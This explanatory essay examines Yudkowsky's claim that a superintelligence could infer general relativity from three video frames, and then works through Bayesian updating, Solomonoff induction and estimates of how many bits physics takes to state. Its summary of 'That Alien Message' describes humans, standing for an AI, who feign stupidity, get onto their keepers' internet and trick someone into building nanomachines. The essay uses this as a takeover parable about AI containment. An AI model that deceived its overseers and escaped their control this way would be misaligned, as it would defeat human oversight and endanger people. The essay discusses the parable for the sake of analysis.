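# Whether a superintelligence could deduce physics from a few frames of video

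## The falling-apple claim and what it means

The falling-apple claim concerns how much a very intelligent reasoner could work out from very little data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it in *That Alien Message*, a short story with an argument in the middle, which he published on the blog Overcoming Bias in May 2008. He wrote that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". A frame is one still image from a video, stored as a grid of numbers. An ordinary webcam takes three of them in about a tenth of a second.

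Einstein needed roughly eight years to develop the same theory, and he started from two centuries of mechanics and astronomy, so it is unsurprising that the sentence became well known and that a physicist eventually rebutted it. But much of the argument has been between people who took the sentence to claim different things, so its wording needs to be examined before the physics.

### The passage and the story around it

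Before introducing the apple, Yudkowsky noted that Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, long before Einstein used it, and that "the physics of our universe is not that complicated in an absolute sense". The reasoner at the webcam is "Bayesian", meaning that it holds a probability for each hypothesis and adjusts them all as data arrive. After three frames, Yudkowsky wrote, the reasoner would have general relativity "under direct consideration", though it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" and might rank below Newtonian mechanics. A single frame might be enough for a guess if it showed "the statics of a bent blade of grass", the balance of forces that keeps it bent.

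The story around this passage takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star every 1.005 seconds, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes line up in time only when observed by telescopes on Earth. Reading each brightening as a 1 and each dimming as a 0 gives a sequence of binary digits.

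Within hours people notice that the bits fall into groups of 32, each made of four groups of 8, and that the sequence nearly repeats from bit 16,385. This would fit a picture with rows of 512 cells, each 32 bits long, in which the second row resembles the first. After a month and a half, 256 rows have arrived, or 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, and the stars stop.

Then the civilisation spends ten years on that one grid and is left with two theories. In one, the grid is a flat image of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers occasionally show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224. The students keep arriving at the same two theories.

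The second grid arrives a decade after the first, and its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the automata theories, because it looks like the same five-dimensional scene with some of the objects slightly moved. Physicists can now write equations of motion. One group looks only at the first 32 rows and finds equations that predict the rest well but leave too much unspecified to run a universe. The third grid, another ten years later, reveals second derivatives, or accelerations, and the leading theory survives only after a major repair. The fourth grid adds little, because third derivatives turn out not to matter in that physics, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as predicted. This is the origin of the third frame in the apple claim, since computing an acceleration requires at least three positions.

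Millennia later, the humans recognise that the pictures show tentacled creatures patiently trying to teach them the word "rock". The creatures are not very bright, live extremely slowly, and seem to be running the human universe as a simulation on their computer. So the humans pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, and trick somebody into mixing vials of proteins that assemble into tiny machines, and the whole episode takes three days in the aliens' time.

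The people of Earth stand for an AI, and the aliens for its human builders. Yudkowsky was arguing against the idea that an AI is safe if people let it see and say very little. He was answering people who told him that finite sensory data puts "a theoretical limit on how much you can deduce about the outside world". He agreed that it does, since each additional bit can on average eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and repeated data add nothing. But he objected that people go from accepting that a limit exists to assuming that it is close to what humans can deduce. His previous essay, *Einstein's Speed*, criticizes the same assumption. In it, the inhabitants of an alternate Earth insist that not even a perfect Bayesian superintelligence could have reached general relativity from the orbit of Mercury alone, since many ad hoc theories would fit it.

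Yudkowsky added a hedge that the later debate has mostly ignored. He wrote that the physicists in his story come nowhere near the limit set by Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of a learner with unlimited computing power. He would have bet at moderate odds that no one, not even a Bayesian superintelligence, will ever come close to that limit, though he did not trust himself to rule it out. The superintelligence watching the webcam is therefore a much better learner than people but not an ideal one, and Yudkowsky suspected that it falls far short. This makes the claim about the apple harder to defend than it would be for an ideal learner.

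### Three theories that are easy to confuse

Newtonian mechanics is a set of rules for how objects respond to forces, which Isaac Newton published in 1687 as three laws. A body with no net force on it keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed. A net force F gives a body of mass m an acceleration a, with F = ma. When one body pushes or pulls another, the other pushes or pulls back equally hard in the opposite direction. The laws don't specify which forces exist, so the forces from springs, wind, magnets and gravity have to be added as separate assumptions. If we assume a steady downward force on the apple, the laws give it a steady downward acceleration g, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. An apple that starts from rest then falls a distance ½gt² in time t.

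In Newtonian gravity, any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant of nature. The same formula covers the apple and the Moon, which made it remarkable. It is a much bolder statement than "things here fall at a steady rate", because it includes the mass of the entire Earth and a dependence on distance that nobody can see by watching an apple drop a metre. Newton worked from Kepler's laws of planetary motion, not from apples, and those laws had taken some forty years of labour and many mistakes. Derman points out in *The Limitations of Machine Learning in Finding the Laws of Nature* that Newton did no experiments to measure the pull between weights.

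General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, treats gravity as the curving of space and time by mass and energy, not as a force. A freely falling body follows the straightest path that the curved geometry allows. An article in Strange Horizons traces the theory to a coincidence in Newton's scheme. The mass that resists acceleration in F = ma is the same as the mass that gravity pulls on, so all bodies fall alike, and Newton's laws don't explain why the two are the same. If falling is a matter of geometry, there is no coincidence to explain. For slow objects in weak gravity, Einstein's and Newton's predictions very nearly agree. The discrepancy astronomers already knew about in 1915 was that Mercury's orbit turned 43 arcseconds, about a hundredth of a degree, more per century than Newton's theory predicted.

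Yudkowsky compared general relativity with Newtonian mechanics. He did not mention Newton's law of gravity in that sentence, although much of the criticism has been about whether three frames could reveal that law. A reasoner could be almost certain of Newtonian mechanics and have no opinion on whether masses attract. It could also know that objects in this room accelerate downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared without having either Newton's theory of gravity or Einstein's. General relativity replaces both Newtonian mechanics and Newton's law of gravity.

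### Four readings

To invent a theory "as a hypothesis" could mean at least four things.

The claim could mean only that the reasoner writes the theory down, somewhere among countless others. This doesn't require seeing an apple, since a program that lists every possible set of equations in order of length will eventually reach Einstein's without any video. One reader commenting on *That Alien Message* said that a single bit is already enough to generate every hypothesis about the universe, leaving an infinite and very flat space to search. Some of Yudkowsky's own arguments support only this reading. He wrote that mathematicians would have invented calculus without ever seeing a billiard ball accelerate. That is plausible, but it means only that the idea would be available when the data arrived, and the data would still be needed to pick it out.

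Or the reasoner keeps general relativity on a short list of theories probable enough to be worth working with. Either the frames or its preference for simple laws must then select that list from all the theories it could write down.

A stronger claim is that the reasoner would rank the theory above every rival. An even stronger claim is that the reasoner would be justified in relying on the theory, for example to correct the clock of a navigation satellite. Ranking first is not enough to justify that, because the best of a million hypotheses may still have a probability of one in a thousand.

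Yudkowsky made the short-list claim. "Direct consideration" means more than writing a hypothesis down, and "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" concedes that it may not rank first. But he didn't attach a probability to the claim or say how long the list would be, which is a real weakness. A human physicist can seriously entertain a handful of theories at a time. A superintelligence might entertain millions, and the claim would then be easy to defend but unexciting, because a place on the list would mean little.

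titotal, the pseudonym of a computational physicist, went after something stronger in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple* (2023), and was open about doing so. On titotal's reading, three frames lead the superintelligence to give a high probability to Newtonian mechanics, "including Newtonian gravity", with the inverse-square law near the top of its ranking. One frame of an apple and one of grass lead it to give a "decently high likelihood" to general relativity.

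titotal gave several reasons for reading the passage like this. The phrases "dominant hypothesis" and "active consideration" imply deduction, titotal argued, and not idle play with equations. Commenters seemed to have understood it that way too. And a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's formula, so the thing to ask is whether the knowledge gained from the frames "could be used to achieve things".

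Usefulness is a sensible test for relying on a theory, but Yudkowsky did not claim that a superintelligence would rely on general relativity. He wrote that the theory would be under "direct" consideration, not "active", and that it might not be the "dominant hypothesis". titotal considered only toying with equations and deducing them, which leaves out the possibility of putting a theory on a short list of hypotheses. Newton's law of gravity was titotal's addition. However, titotal also made an argument that does apply to the original claim, which is that when simpler physics accounts for everything in view, there is no reason to consider general relativity at all. If that is right, the theory does not make the short list.

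Other retellings differ more from the original. The LessWrong post *superintelligence and physical law*, which is about equation-finding software, describes the feat as finding Newton's laws from three frames of a falling apple. In 2022 another LessWrong writer remembered Yudkowsky as suggesting that a superintelligence could infer *the laws of physics* from one frame. In Arthur Frost's adaptation of the story for an animated film (2024), children marvel that people worked out "practically the entire physics of another universe from four images". Yudkowsky's fictional physicists did less, since the physics of the aliens' universe is still "not fully known" to them thousands of years after the first grid.

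### The debate since 2008

Stronger readings of the claim appeared almost at once. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader asked for a proof of concept in which a limited version of an ideal learner would be shown a picture of bent grass or three frames of a ball. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the reader wrote, general relativity ought to be the *most probable* hypothesis after those images. The reply was that any AI able to pass such a test would be fatally dangerous unless someone had already worked out how to make it friendly. The reader reasonably answered that a small demonstration does not require a full AI.

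A second objection from that thread has held up better. The people in the story have lived in a world with its own physics and studied it for centuries, so they can arrive at alien physics by modifying what they know. Nobody had explained how an AI without any such experience would start from a couple of frames. This makes the story weak evidence for the apple claim. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that a preference for simple laws, applied to every computable universe, can substitute for experience. That is a claim about ideal learners, and the story does not illustrate it.

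In 2009 a LessWrong contributor cited real machines as support for the claim, including a Cornell University program that had recovered conservation laws from measurements of moving pendulums. Sceptics answered that the researchers had done most of the work by choosing a clean system, measuring the right variables and telling the program what kind of law to look for. Yudkowsky agreed with the sceptics. He wrote that the result did not support what he had said about superintelligence and was "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". He still kept the claim itself, and since then he seems neither to have withdrawn the apple sentence nor to have defended it at any length.

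LessWrong re-ran his old essays in 2012 with summaries, one of which weakened the claim. In that summary, a huge team of physicists and cryptographers deduces principles "on the order of Galilean gravity", meaning constant acceleration, from one or two frames. A reader objected that general relativity is much more complicated than Newtonian mechanics and requires facts that three frames do not contain, such as the finite speed of light. The reader later withdrew the comment.

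The writer who recalled the one-frame version in 2022 called it "somewhere between deeply magical and utter nonsense". Someone replied that the feat sounded barely superhuman, and the argument about file formats that followed led to a contest to decode an unlabelled file. titotal's post followed in April 2023. Frost's script came out in September 2024, after Yudkowsky had reviewed it. It keeps the grids and the argument about limits on information but leaves out the webcam and the apple. It mentions relativity only as an example of a theory that Einstein worked out years before he could test it. It is impossible to tell from the script whether anyone left out the apple to back away quietly from the claim.

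### What hangs on it for AI risk

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks that a dangerous AI would have to learn physics from a webcam. A 2008 commenter on Overcoming Bias observed that a system with even read-only access to the internet could draw on all of human knowledge and ignore the frames. In closing, titotal similarly conceded that no real artificial general intelligence would be "anywhere near as constrained" as the one in the thought experiment, and doubted that hearing about the limits of a two-frame AI would reassure anybody.

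titotal did want to keep a principle, which is that some deductions need the right observations and often purpose-built equipment, and that no amount of intelligence can make up for their absence. This has consequences for risk. If it holds widely, an AI that wanted to develop some new technology in secret would have to run experiments, and experiments take time, materials and helpers. The apple is an extreme case of a question that does matter, namely how far thinking can replace experiment.

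Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, replied to titotal's post. He argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newtonian gravity to a mind fluent in the mathematics. He chose not to defend the three-frame claim, writing that it might or might not be an overstatement and did not seem relevant to anything he cared about. He already believed that Yudkowsky sometimes makes claims much stronger than his larger point requires, and that some of these claims turn out to be false.

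The story itself gives Byrnes some support. When the humans finally move against the aliens, they get online and read the aliens' physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had", rather than relying on what they deduced from the grids. So at the point where the danger becomes practical, the parable requires only a mind that can extract more from existing evidence than its keepers did, which is a weaker and more believable assumption than the apple claim.

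Readers of Frost's script on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a separate question, whether the parable is a good guide to AI. One called it a fun story but a really bad analogy, because the humans in it have a universe's worth of computing power and can do their own experiments, whereas an AI has only the hardware that people give it. The reader added that such an AI would come after many weaker systems, whose misbehaviour might have made people wary. Another reader agreed that the analogy was poor but thought it a fair way to convey why very superhuman AIs would be a grave problem if their aims were wrong.

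The apple sentence has also been used as evidence about its author. In 2025 a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that Yudkowsky and others tend to overstate what intelligence alone can achieve. The commenter offered the passage as "Exhibit A" and linked to titotal's rebuttal, while mentioning not having read all of it. Someone replied that Newtonian gravity is a strange theory, since its force has to cross any distance instantly, and that a superintelligence familiar with curved geometry would have general relativity as at least *one* of its hypotheses. The commenter answered that three frames of passive observation are not enough "to conclude much of anything". They could both be right, since a superintelligence might consider general relativity without having enough evidence to conclude that it is true.

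## How an ideal reasoner learns from data

An ideal reasoner is an imagined mind that weighs every computable hypothesis by the rules of probability, with no limit on computation. Yudkowsky's superintelligence falls short of that, by his own account, but the argument for the apple claim borrows most of its force from the ideal. He did not number his premises. Written out, they come to something like this:

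1. Three frames of video contain millions of bits.
2. A short program can state the true laws of physics.
3. An ideal reasoner gives short hypotheses a higher prior, meaning a higher probability before it sees any data.
4. An ideal reasoner wastes none of the evidence in the frames.
5. So after a few frames the true laws stand out from their rivals.

To test the first premise, we have to count only the bits that bear on the laws, because most of the bits in a frame describe the scene or random variation in the pixels. To test the second, we have to measure bridge rules as well as the equations, because a program that reproduces a picture also needs rules connecting the laws to the place, the objects, the camera and the file format. The third depends on the language used to measure length. The fourth is true of the ideal reasoner by definition, but anything people could build might not come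 close. Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion could fail because several incompatible laws might predict the same frames.

### Bayes' rule in odds and bits

Suppose a reasoner is deciding whether dropped objects speed up as they fall or fall at a steady speed. It starts with odds of 1 to 16 that they speed up. The camera is imprecise, so the reasoner uses a crude test. A falling apple passes if it moves at least two pixels further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. An apple would pass 80% of the time if objects speed up, and 10% of the time, because of random error, if they fall at a steady speed.

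The apple passes. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, here 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:16 by 8 gives odds of 1:2. If a second apple, dropped separately, also passes, the odds rise to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

Base-2 logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. A ratio of 8 is 3 bits of evidence, because 2³ = 8. The reasoner started at −4 bits, gained 3 from each apple and ended at +2. If the second apple had failed the test, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.9, which is about −2.2 bits, and the reasoner would have ended at about −3.2 bits, or odds of 1 to 9.

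Replaying the first clip adds no evidence. Both hypotheses predict that the copy will match the original, so the likelihood ratio is 1, or zero bits of evidence. New data also provides no evidence between two hypotheses that make the same predictions about it. If Newton's and Einstein's theories give the same probability to every pixel of a ten-megabyte image, the image provides zero bits of evidence for one over the other, although it may settle what colour the apple is.

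### How much one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky wrote that each new bit can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. *That Alien Message* adds that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

Yudkowsky's halving limit is easy to check when every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty. Let p be the total probability of the hypotheses that predict a 1. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates the other 1 − p, and a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected loss is 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half at p = ½. The limit is therefore correct on average, but a single bit can eliminate more than half of the probability. At p = 0.9, a 0 eliminates nine tenths of it, but a 0 arrives only one time in ten, so the expected loss is 18%.

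Halving a set of a million hypotheses twenty times leaves about one, and a law with a prior of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ needs only about 500 perfectly informative bits to become a serious contender. A single grid in Yudkowsky's story had more than four million bits, which helps explain why he thought the limit on learning from data lay far above anything people achieve.

But real pixels are seldom perfectly informative. Suppose two laws start out equally probable, and a certain bit of the image is a 1 with probability 0.51 under the first law and 0.49 under the second. Observing that bit provides, on average, about 0.0003 bits of information about the law. It would take roughly 3,500 independent bits like this to provide as much information as one clean yes-or-no answer. A bit that depends only on the scene or the noise provides no information about the law.

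Yudkowsky was right to object when people assume that the limit must be modest. But a very high bound does not imply that three particular frames come anywhere near it. As his remark about correlation implies, that depends on how strongly the pixels of a falling apple correlate with the choice between Newton and Einstein, which he did not estimate.

### Solomonoff induction, step by step

Bayes' rule specifies how to revise prior probabilities but not how to choose them. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff assigned prior probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the computer inputs that produce them. He presented few rigorous results at the time, and Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the rigorous framework around 1970.

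The first step in the construction is to write all the data as one string of 0s and 1s, called x. Any file is already such a string, so three frames of video need no special treatment.

The hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. A program counts as an explanation of the data x if its output begins with x, and anything it prints after x is its prediction. The hypotheses therefore include any law that a computer can simulate. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that every physical system we know of is computable in this sense, but this is still an assumption about nature that is hard to check.

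Each program then gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so a 7-bit program has weight 1/128 and each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter derive this preference for simplicity from treating all programs alike. If all 1,024 strings of ten bits get equal shares, a 7-bit program gets 8/1,024 of the total, or 1/128, because the remaining three bits can be filled in eight ways. The weight is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.

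The probability of the data is the sum of these weights:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum runs over all programs p that print a string beginning with x, except those that are padded versions of shorter programs. The reasoner assigns a probability of M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)) to the next bit being 1, where x0 and x1 mean x followed by a 0 and a 1.

Suppose, as a toy example, that the data are 01010101 and only three programs print them. One is 5 bits long and alternates forever. The other two are 9 and 10 bits long, and both print a 1 next. Their weights are 32/1,024, 2/1,024 and 1/1,024, so the reasoner gives a probability of 32/35, or 91%, that the next bit is a 0. If it is a 1 instead, the alternating program is ruled out permanently and the other two split all the probability 2 to 1. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs fit any data, but the very long ones add very little.

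The scheme also handles noise. A program can encode a law and then list the random deviations from it. That list is long, but every law that predicts the data equally well needs one of about the same length, so the list doesn't affect how those laws compare. Hypotheses can also be rules that give probabilities rather than definite bits. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the two versions agree up to a constant factor.

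General relativity is therefore on this reasoner's list before the webcam is turned on. Rathmanner and Hutter count this as an advantage because it removes an old puzzle about whether data can support a theory that was devised to explain them. Every theory already has its prior, and a theory that fits the data only because its text contains a copy of them is long and gets little weight. In the apple case, the only remaining question is how much weight general relativity gets.

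*That Alien Message* illustrates the same idea with a thought experiment in which a reasoner simulates every possible universe that has simple physics and looks for the ones containing an Earth whose stars flicker in the observed order. Even the slightest correlation between the flickering and anything else in those universes is information.

### The convergence bound

In 1978 Solomonoff proved the theorem that gives the apple claim its best support. Let μ be the process that really generates the data, and K(μ) its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that states it. At each step, take the difference between the reasoner's probability for the next bit and the true probability, and square it. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restates the result, which is that the expected total of these squared errors, over the whole future, is at most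 about

(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 × K(μ)

The proof starts from the fact that the reasoner's mixture of hypotheses includes the true process with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). The probability it gives to any data is therefore at least that fraction of the true probability. A predictor's surprise is defined as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The reasoner's total surprise can then exceed that of someone who knew μ all along by at most K(μ) bits, however long the data run. On average, the extra surprise from each prediction is at least a fixed multiple of its squared error, so the expected total of the squared errors is also finite.

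If the true process takes 1,000 bits to state, the ideal reasoner's total squared error is at most about 347. Guessing "50-50" for every bit of a perfectly predictable sequence would give a squared error of 0.25 each time, so the total would reach 347 in fewer than 1,400 bits. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, adds that bad luck hardly changes the limit on total error, since for a closely related measure of error, the chance of exceeding the corresponding bound by more than 10 is below 1%.

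The theorem assumes only that a program can describe the process, so it holds for apples, stock prices and weather alike. If a short program can describe the whole process that produces the pixels, an ideal reasoner can make only a small amount of error before it predicts them about as well as anyone could, and it might make all of that error within the first frame.

K(μ) covers the whole process that generates the file, including the camera, the apple and the garden behind it. We therefore can't work out how soon the reasoner would find Einstein's equations by using their length alone as K(μ).

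### Good predictions without the right law

Even with the right value of K(μ), the theorem guarantees only good predictions. Hutter writes that in this setting "we are not interested in identifying the true environment". If two programs predict the same bits forever, the reasoner will always split its credence between them and has no need to choose one.

In his proof for the deterministic case, the total weight of the surviving hypotheses falls towards a limit c as data accumulate. This limit is at least w, the true hypothesis's initial weight. The probability of the true hypothesis therefore approaches w/c, which equals 1 only if every rival eventually makes a wrong prediction.

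Applying this to the apple makes the short-list claim fairly exact. Suppose that Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same pixels over three frames. Their relative odds then stay at their prior value. If general relativity takes 10 bits more to state, its odds against Newton are 1 to 1,024, and a superintelligence considering a million hypotheses could reasonably include it. If it takes 100 bits more, the odds are about 1 to 10³⁰. Under these assumptions, no number of similar frames would change either figure, although the video may still raise the odds of both theories against physics in which apples don't fall.

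The theorem also limits only the sum of the errors, not when they happen. The reasoner might make all of them in the first three frames, which are the only ones it gets, or it might make some much later. Solomonoff described a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are tiny, then makes larger errors when it is suddenly asked about linguistics. The bound still holds, because a process that can answer both kinds of question takes longer to describe, so K(μ) was larger than it looked. Similarly, a reasoner watching a garden wall through a webcam could become excellent at predicting brick and still have almost everything to learn when an apple drops past.

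A related difficulty is that physics governs only some of the bits. The law of falling determines where the apple will be in the third frame, but not the texture of its skin, at least not in any way that matters here. Ideally, a guarantee would cover the relevant bits alone. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) studies sequences in which a simple rule fixes some bits and leaves the others free, for instance when every second bit repeats the one before. Its example is a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic account of how films come about is enormously complex, so Solomonoff's bound, which covers the whole sequence, guarantees very little.

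The proven bound for the rule-governed bits is much weaker. The sum of squared errors on them stays finite, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the length k of the rule, with a factor of 2^(2k). For a 20-bit rule, that factor is about a trillion, many times the number of bits in three frames. For rules that sort inputs into two classes within a fixed time limit, a better proven bound grows roughly as k³, but k³ is still a billion for a 1,000-bit rule. For some rules, the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, though very slowly.

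These are worst-case upper bounds, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential one can be improved. An ideal reasoner might do far better on actual apples, but Solomonoff's theorem does not guarantee that it would learn the law of falling from three frames. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as the key justification for using the method on "long sequences of low complexity", whereas three frames of a garden are a short sequence of rather high complexity.

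### Whose computer measures the length?

Description length depends on the programming language or, in the theory's terms, the reference machine. A hypothesis that takes one line in a language with a built-in command for differential equations may take a page in another. The invariance theorem limits this difference. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first reading a translation program, so lengths measured on two machines differ by at most the length of that program, whatever the hypothesis.

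The constant stops mattering once there is enough data. If the translator is 1,000 bits long and the evidence eventually favours one law by a million bits, the choice of machine doesn't affect the conclusion. But when data is short, that choice may determine the result. A machine that shortens a rival law's program by 1,000 bits multiplies that law's odds by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and it takes 1,000 bits of evidence against the law to cancel the advantage. If the available frames hold only 50 bits about the laws, they can't cancel it, and the choice of machine determines the answer.

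Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses a long row of zeros to show that the reasoner's prediction can depend on the choice of machine. On a natural machine, the shortest program that fits prints zeros forever, so the reasoner expects another zero. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, a program that prints some zeros and then switches to ones is shorter, so the reasoner expects a one. The theory gives no reason to prefer the first machine. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, agrees and warns that the invariance theorem reassures people more than it should. He writes that the difference a change of machine makes to the complexity of a particular sequence can be "literally anything".

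There are three replies, and they differ in how much they help with the apple.

With probability 1, two reasoners whose priors are based on different universal machines will end up making the same predictions if they see enough of the same data. Neth accepts this theorem but notes that it doesn't resolve worries about the short run, which is where a reasoner with only three frames would be.

Another reply is that some machines are more natural than others, and the grue-like ones are contrived. Most people will find some truth in this. The translator between two natural machines may be only hundreds or thousands of bits long, which is small compared with a video file. But the ranking of Newton and Einstein depends on the difference in length between their theories of gravity, and the translator is not so small compared with that difference. Neth reports that Rathmanner and Hutter looked into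 whether some machines are more natural than others and reached no firm conclusion.

Solomonoff's reply was to treat the reference machine as the place where prior knowledge goes in. A researcher who expects certain concepts to be useful can give them short definitions, which shortens the true hypothesis and reduces the errors. This is sensible practical advice, but it changes what the apple claim would show. A reasoner whose machine has a short command for curved geometry already has some information about physics before it sees any apple. The 2008 commenter raised the same problem by objecting that the people in Yudkowsky's story bring centuries of their own physics to the alien pictures.

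### Is simplicity a guide to truth?

Rathmanner and Hutter call the universal prior "completely objective" and believe it provides a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. They start by treating all programs alike and, with no other assumption about the world, end up favouring short ones.

Sterkenburg is not persuaded. He points out that the prior one gets from coin tosses can also be written in other ways, for example by feeding the machine bits from a different random source, and the link between short programs and high probability is then less clear. The method is reliable in the long run because it gives every computable hypothesis *some* weight. The proofs use that property, and a prior with no evident bias toward simplicity could have it too. He concludes that every prior, even one called universal, embodies assumptions about the world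 that may suit some circumstances and not others.

Part of the case for preferring short programs holds despite his criticism. The weights of infinitely many programs can add up to at most 1, so any prior must give nearly all long programs very small weights. But this does not determine which short programs should get large weights, and it gives no reason to think that the laws of our universe can be written as a short program on a machine chosen in advance. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a paper on why neural networks generalise well, reviews the dispute and concludes that philosophers have not yet settled it.

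The apple claim needs the stronger version. The reasoner has to prefer short hypotheses, and the true laws also have to be short by the reasoner's own measure. Physicists have been lucky with simple equations so far, which is some evidence that the laws are short, but that evidence comes from centuries of experiments that the reasoner at the webcam doesn't have.

### An ideal that nobody can run

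No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print x. Some programs run for a very long time without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether they ever will.

No computable method can do as well as the ideal reasoner, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 with a short argument. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence of bits in which each bit is a 0 if the predictor, given the bits so far, puts the probability of a 1 at one half or more, and a 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the bit that comes next more than an even chance. So every computable predictor will fail forever on some computable pattern that the ideal reasoner would learn.

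Defenders of Solomonoff's method answer that it is a "gold standard", as Solomonoff called it, which real systems can approximate by searching only programs that finish within a given time. The approximation improves with more time and would match the ideal with unlimited time. This seems a reasonable way to think about progress in machine learning, and it is close to how Yudkowsky used the idea.

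Sterkenburg objects that the standard is too easy to meet. For any computable predictor, even a bad one, somebody could design a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation. The ideal is attractive because it is guaranteed to learn every computable pattern, and every approximation loses that guarantee. Proponents can fairly reply that nobody would choose such a machine. But then they need reasons for preferring one machine to another, and Sterkenburg thinks those reasons will turn out to be ordinary assumptions about the world.

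Neth noticed that the two most popular defences undermine each other. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that all the priors converge, and they recommend approximations to deal with uncomputability. But by Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. If they do, the convergence theorem no longer applies. Two reasoners using these approximations might disagree forever, and shared evidence could even drive them towards complete disagreement.

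Three frames of the apple are too few for convergence anyway, so its loss hardly matters here. The dependence on the starting point matters a great deal, because a superintelligence on real hardware would have a computable prior shaped by its designers and training. After a tenth of a second of video, the probability it assigned to general relativity would still depend heavily on that prior.

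## How many bits it takes to state the laws of physics

The second premise of the argument is that a short program can state the true laws of physics. Even titotal agrees that the laws are not very complicated to write down. But an ideal reasoner halves a theory's prior for every extra bit, so the argument needs an estimate of the program's length. Published and unpublished guesses range from 10 to 160,000 bits, mostly because people counted different things.

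### Estimates from ten bits to 160,000

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gave a figure of 500 bits, or about sixty characters of text, for a program that generates the whole universe from its laws, including every galaxy and quantum branch. He hedged the figure by adding "or whatever the size of the true laws of physics" is when written out.

A LessWrong reader later asked where the number came from. One answer was that it was a guess, stated as a number because that looked better. Another was that string theory, a candidate for a unified theory of physics, allows around 2⁵⁰⁰ possible universes, so picking one takes 500 bits. Physicists more often quote 10⁵⁰⁰, which would take about 1,660 bits, and the program would also have to state string theory itself. The reader who had asked thought that each constant of nature would take 20 to 30 bits. For 26 constants, that comes to 520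 to 780 bits, not counting the equations.

People arguing about relativity and video have usually guessed higher. A commenter on titotal's post estimated that general relativity, or a quantum field theory, would take less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits) of Python. In another LessWrong discussion, someone put general relativity at a few thousand bits of Python, and thought that a simulation with unlimited computing power would take an afternoon to write and probably fewer than 500 lines. These last two figures seem inconsistent. A few thousand bits would be a few dozen lines at most, while 500 lines of thirty characters come to 120,000 bits, which ordinary compression might reduce to 30,000.

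All of these guesses leave out the bits needed to define the programming language. Python already has arithmetic, lists and loops, but a reasoner starting from a bare universal machine needs extra bits to define them. The guesses about general relativity also leave out matter. Einstein's equations relate the curvature of space and time to the matter and energy present, but they do not specify what kinds of matter exist. A program containing only those equations could simulate two black holes in orbit, but it could not simulate an apple.

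Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, made a more complete estimate. He allowed one page for gravity and the Standard Model (the accepted theory of all the other known forces and particles), including their twenty or so constants, a second page to define the symbols, and a third to define numbers and sets. He thought that turning this into a C program that simulates the universe would take about ten pages in total, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). He conjectured that the shortest program might be a tenth of that, and called the numbers a quick rule of thumb. He also warned that the axioms are probably inconsistent and that it isn't obvious how to get from them to a working simulation. His range has some informal support from a LessWrong reader who had simulated the strong nuclear force in a few hundred lines of code and expected the rest of the Standard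 Model to add only a few more.

The smallest figures come from physicists who wanted to know how much was left to explain. In *Seeking Inspiration from the Standard Model in Order to Go Beyond it*, from the early 1990s, Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh counted a constant k with measurement uncertainty Δk as log₂(k/Δk) bits, so a value known to one part in a thousand takes about 10 bits. They added a few bits for each constant that is surprisingly large or small. The constants of the Standard Model came to between 143 and 155 bits, over a third of them for the masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives. The choice of forces, particles and dimensions added 21 more. For instance, they counted having three dimensions of space and one of time as about 3 bits, because it was one of nine equally simple or simpler options.

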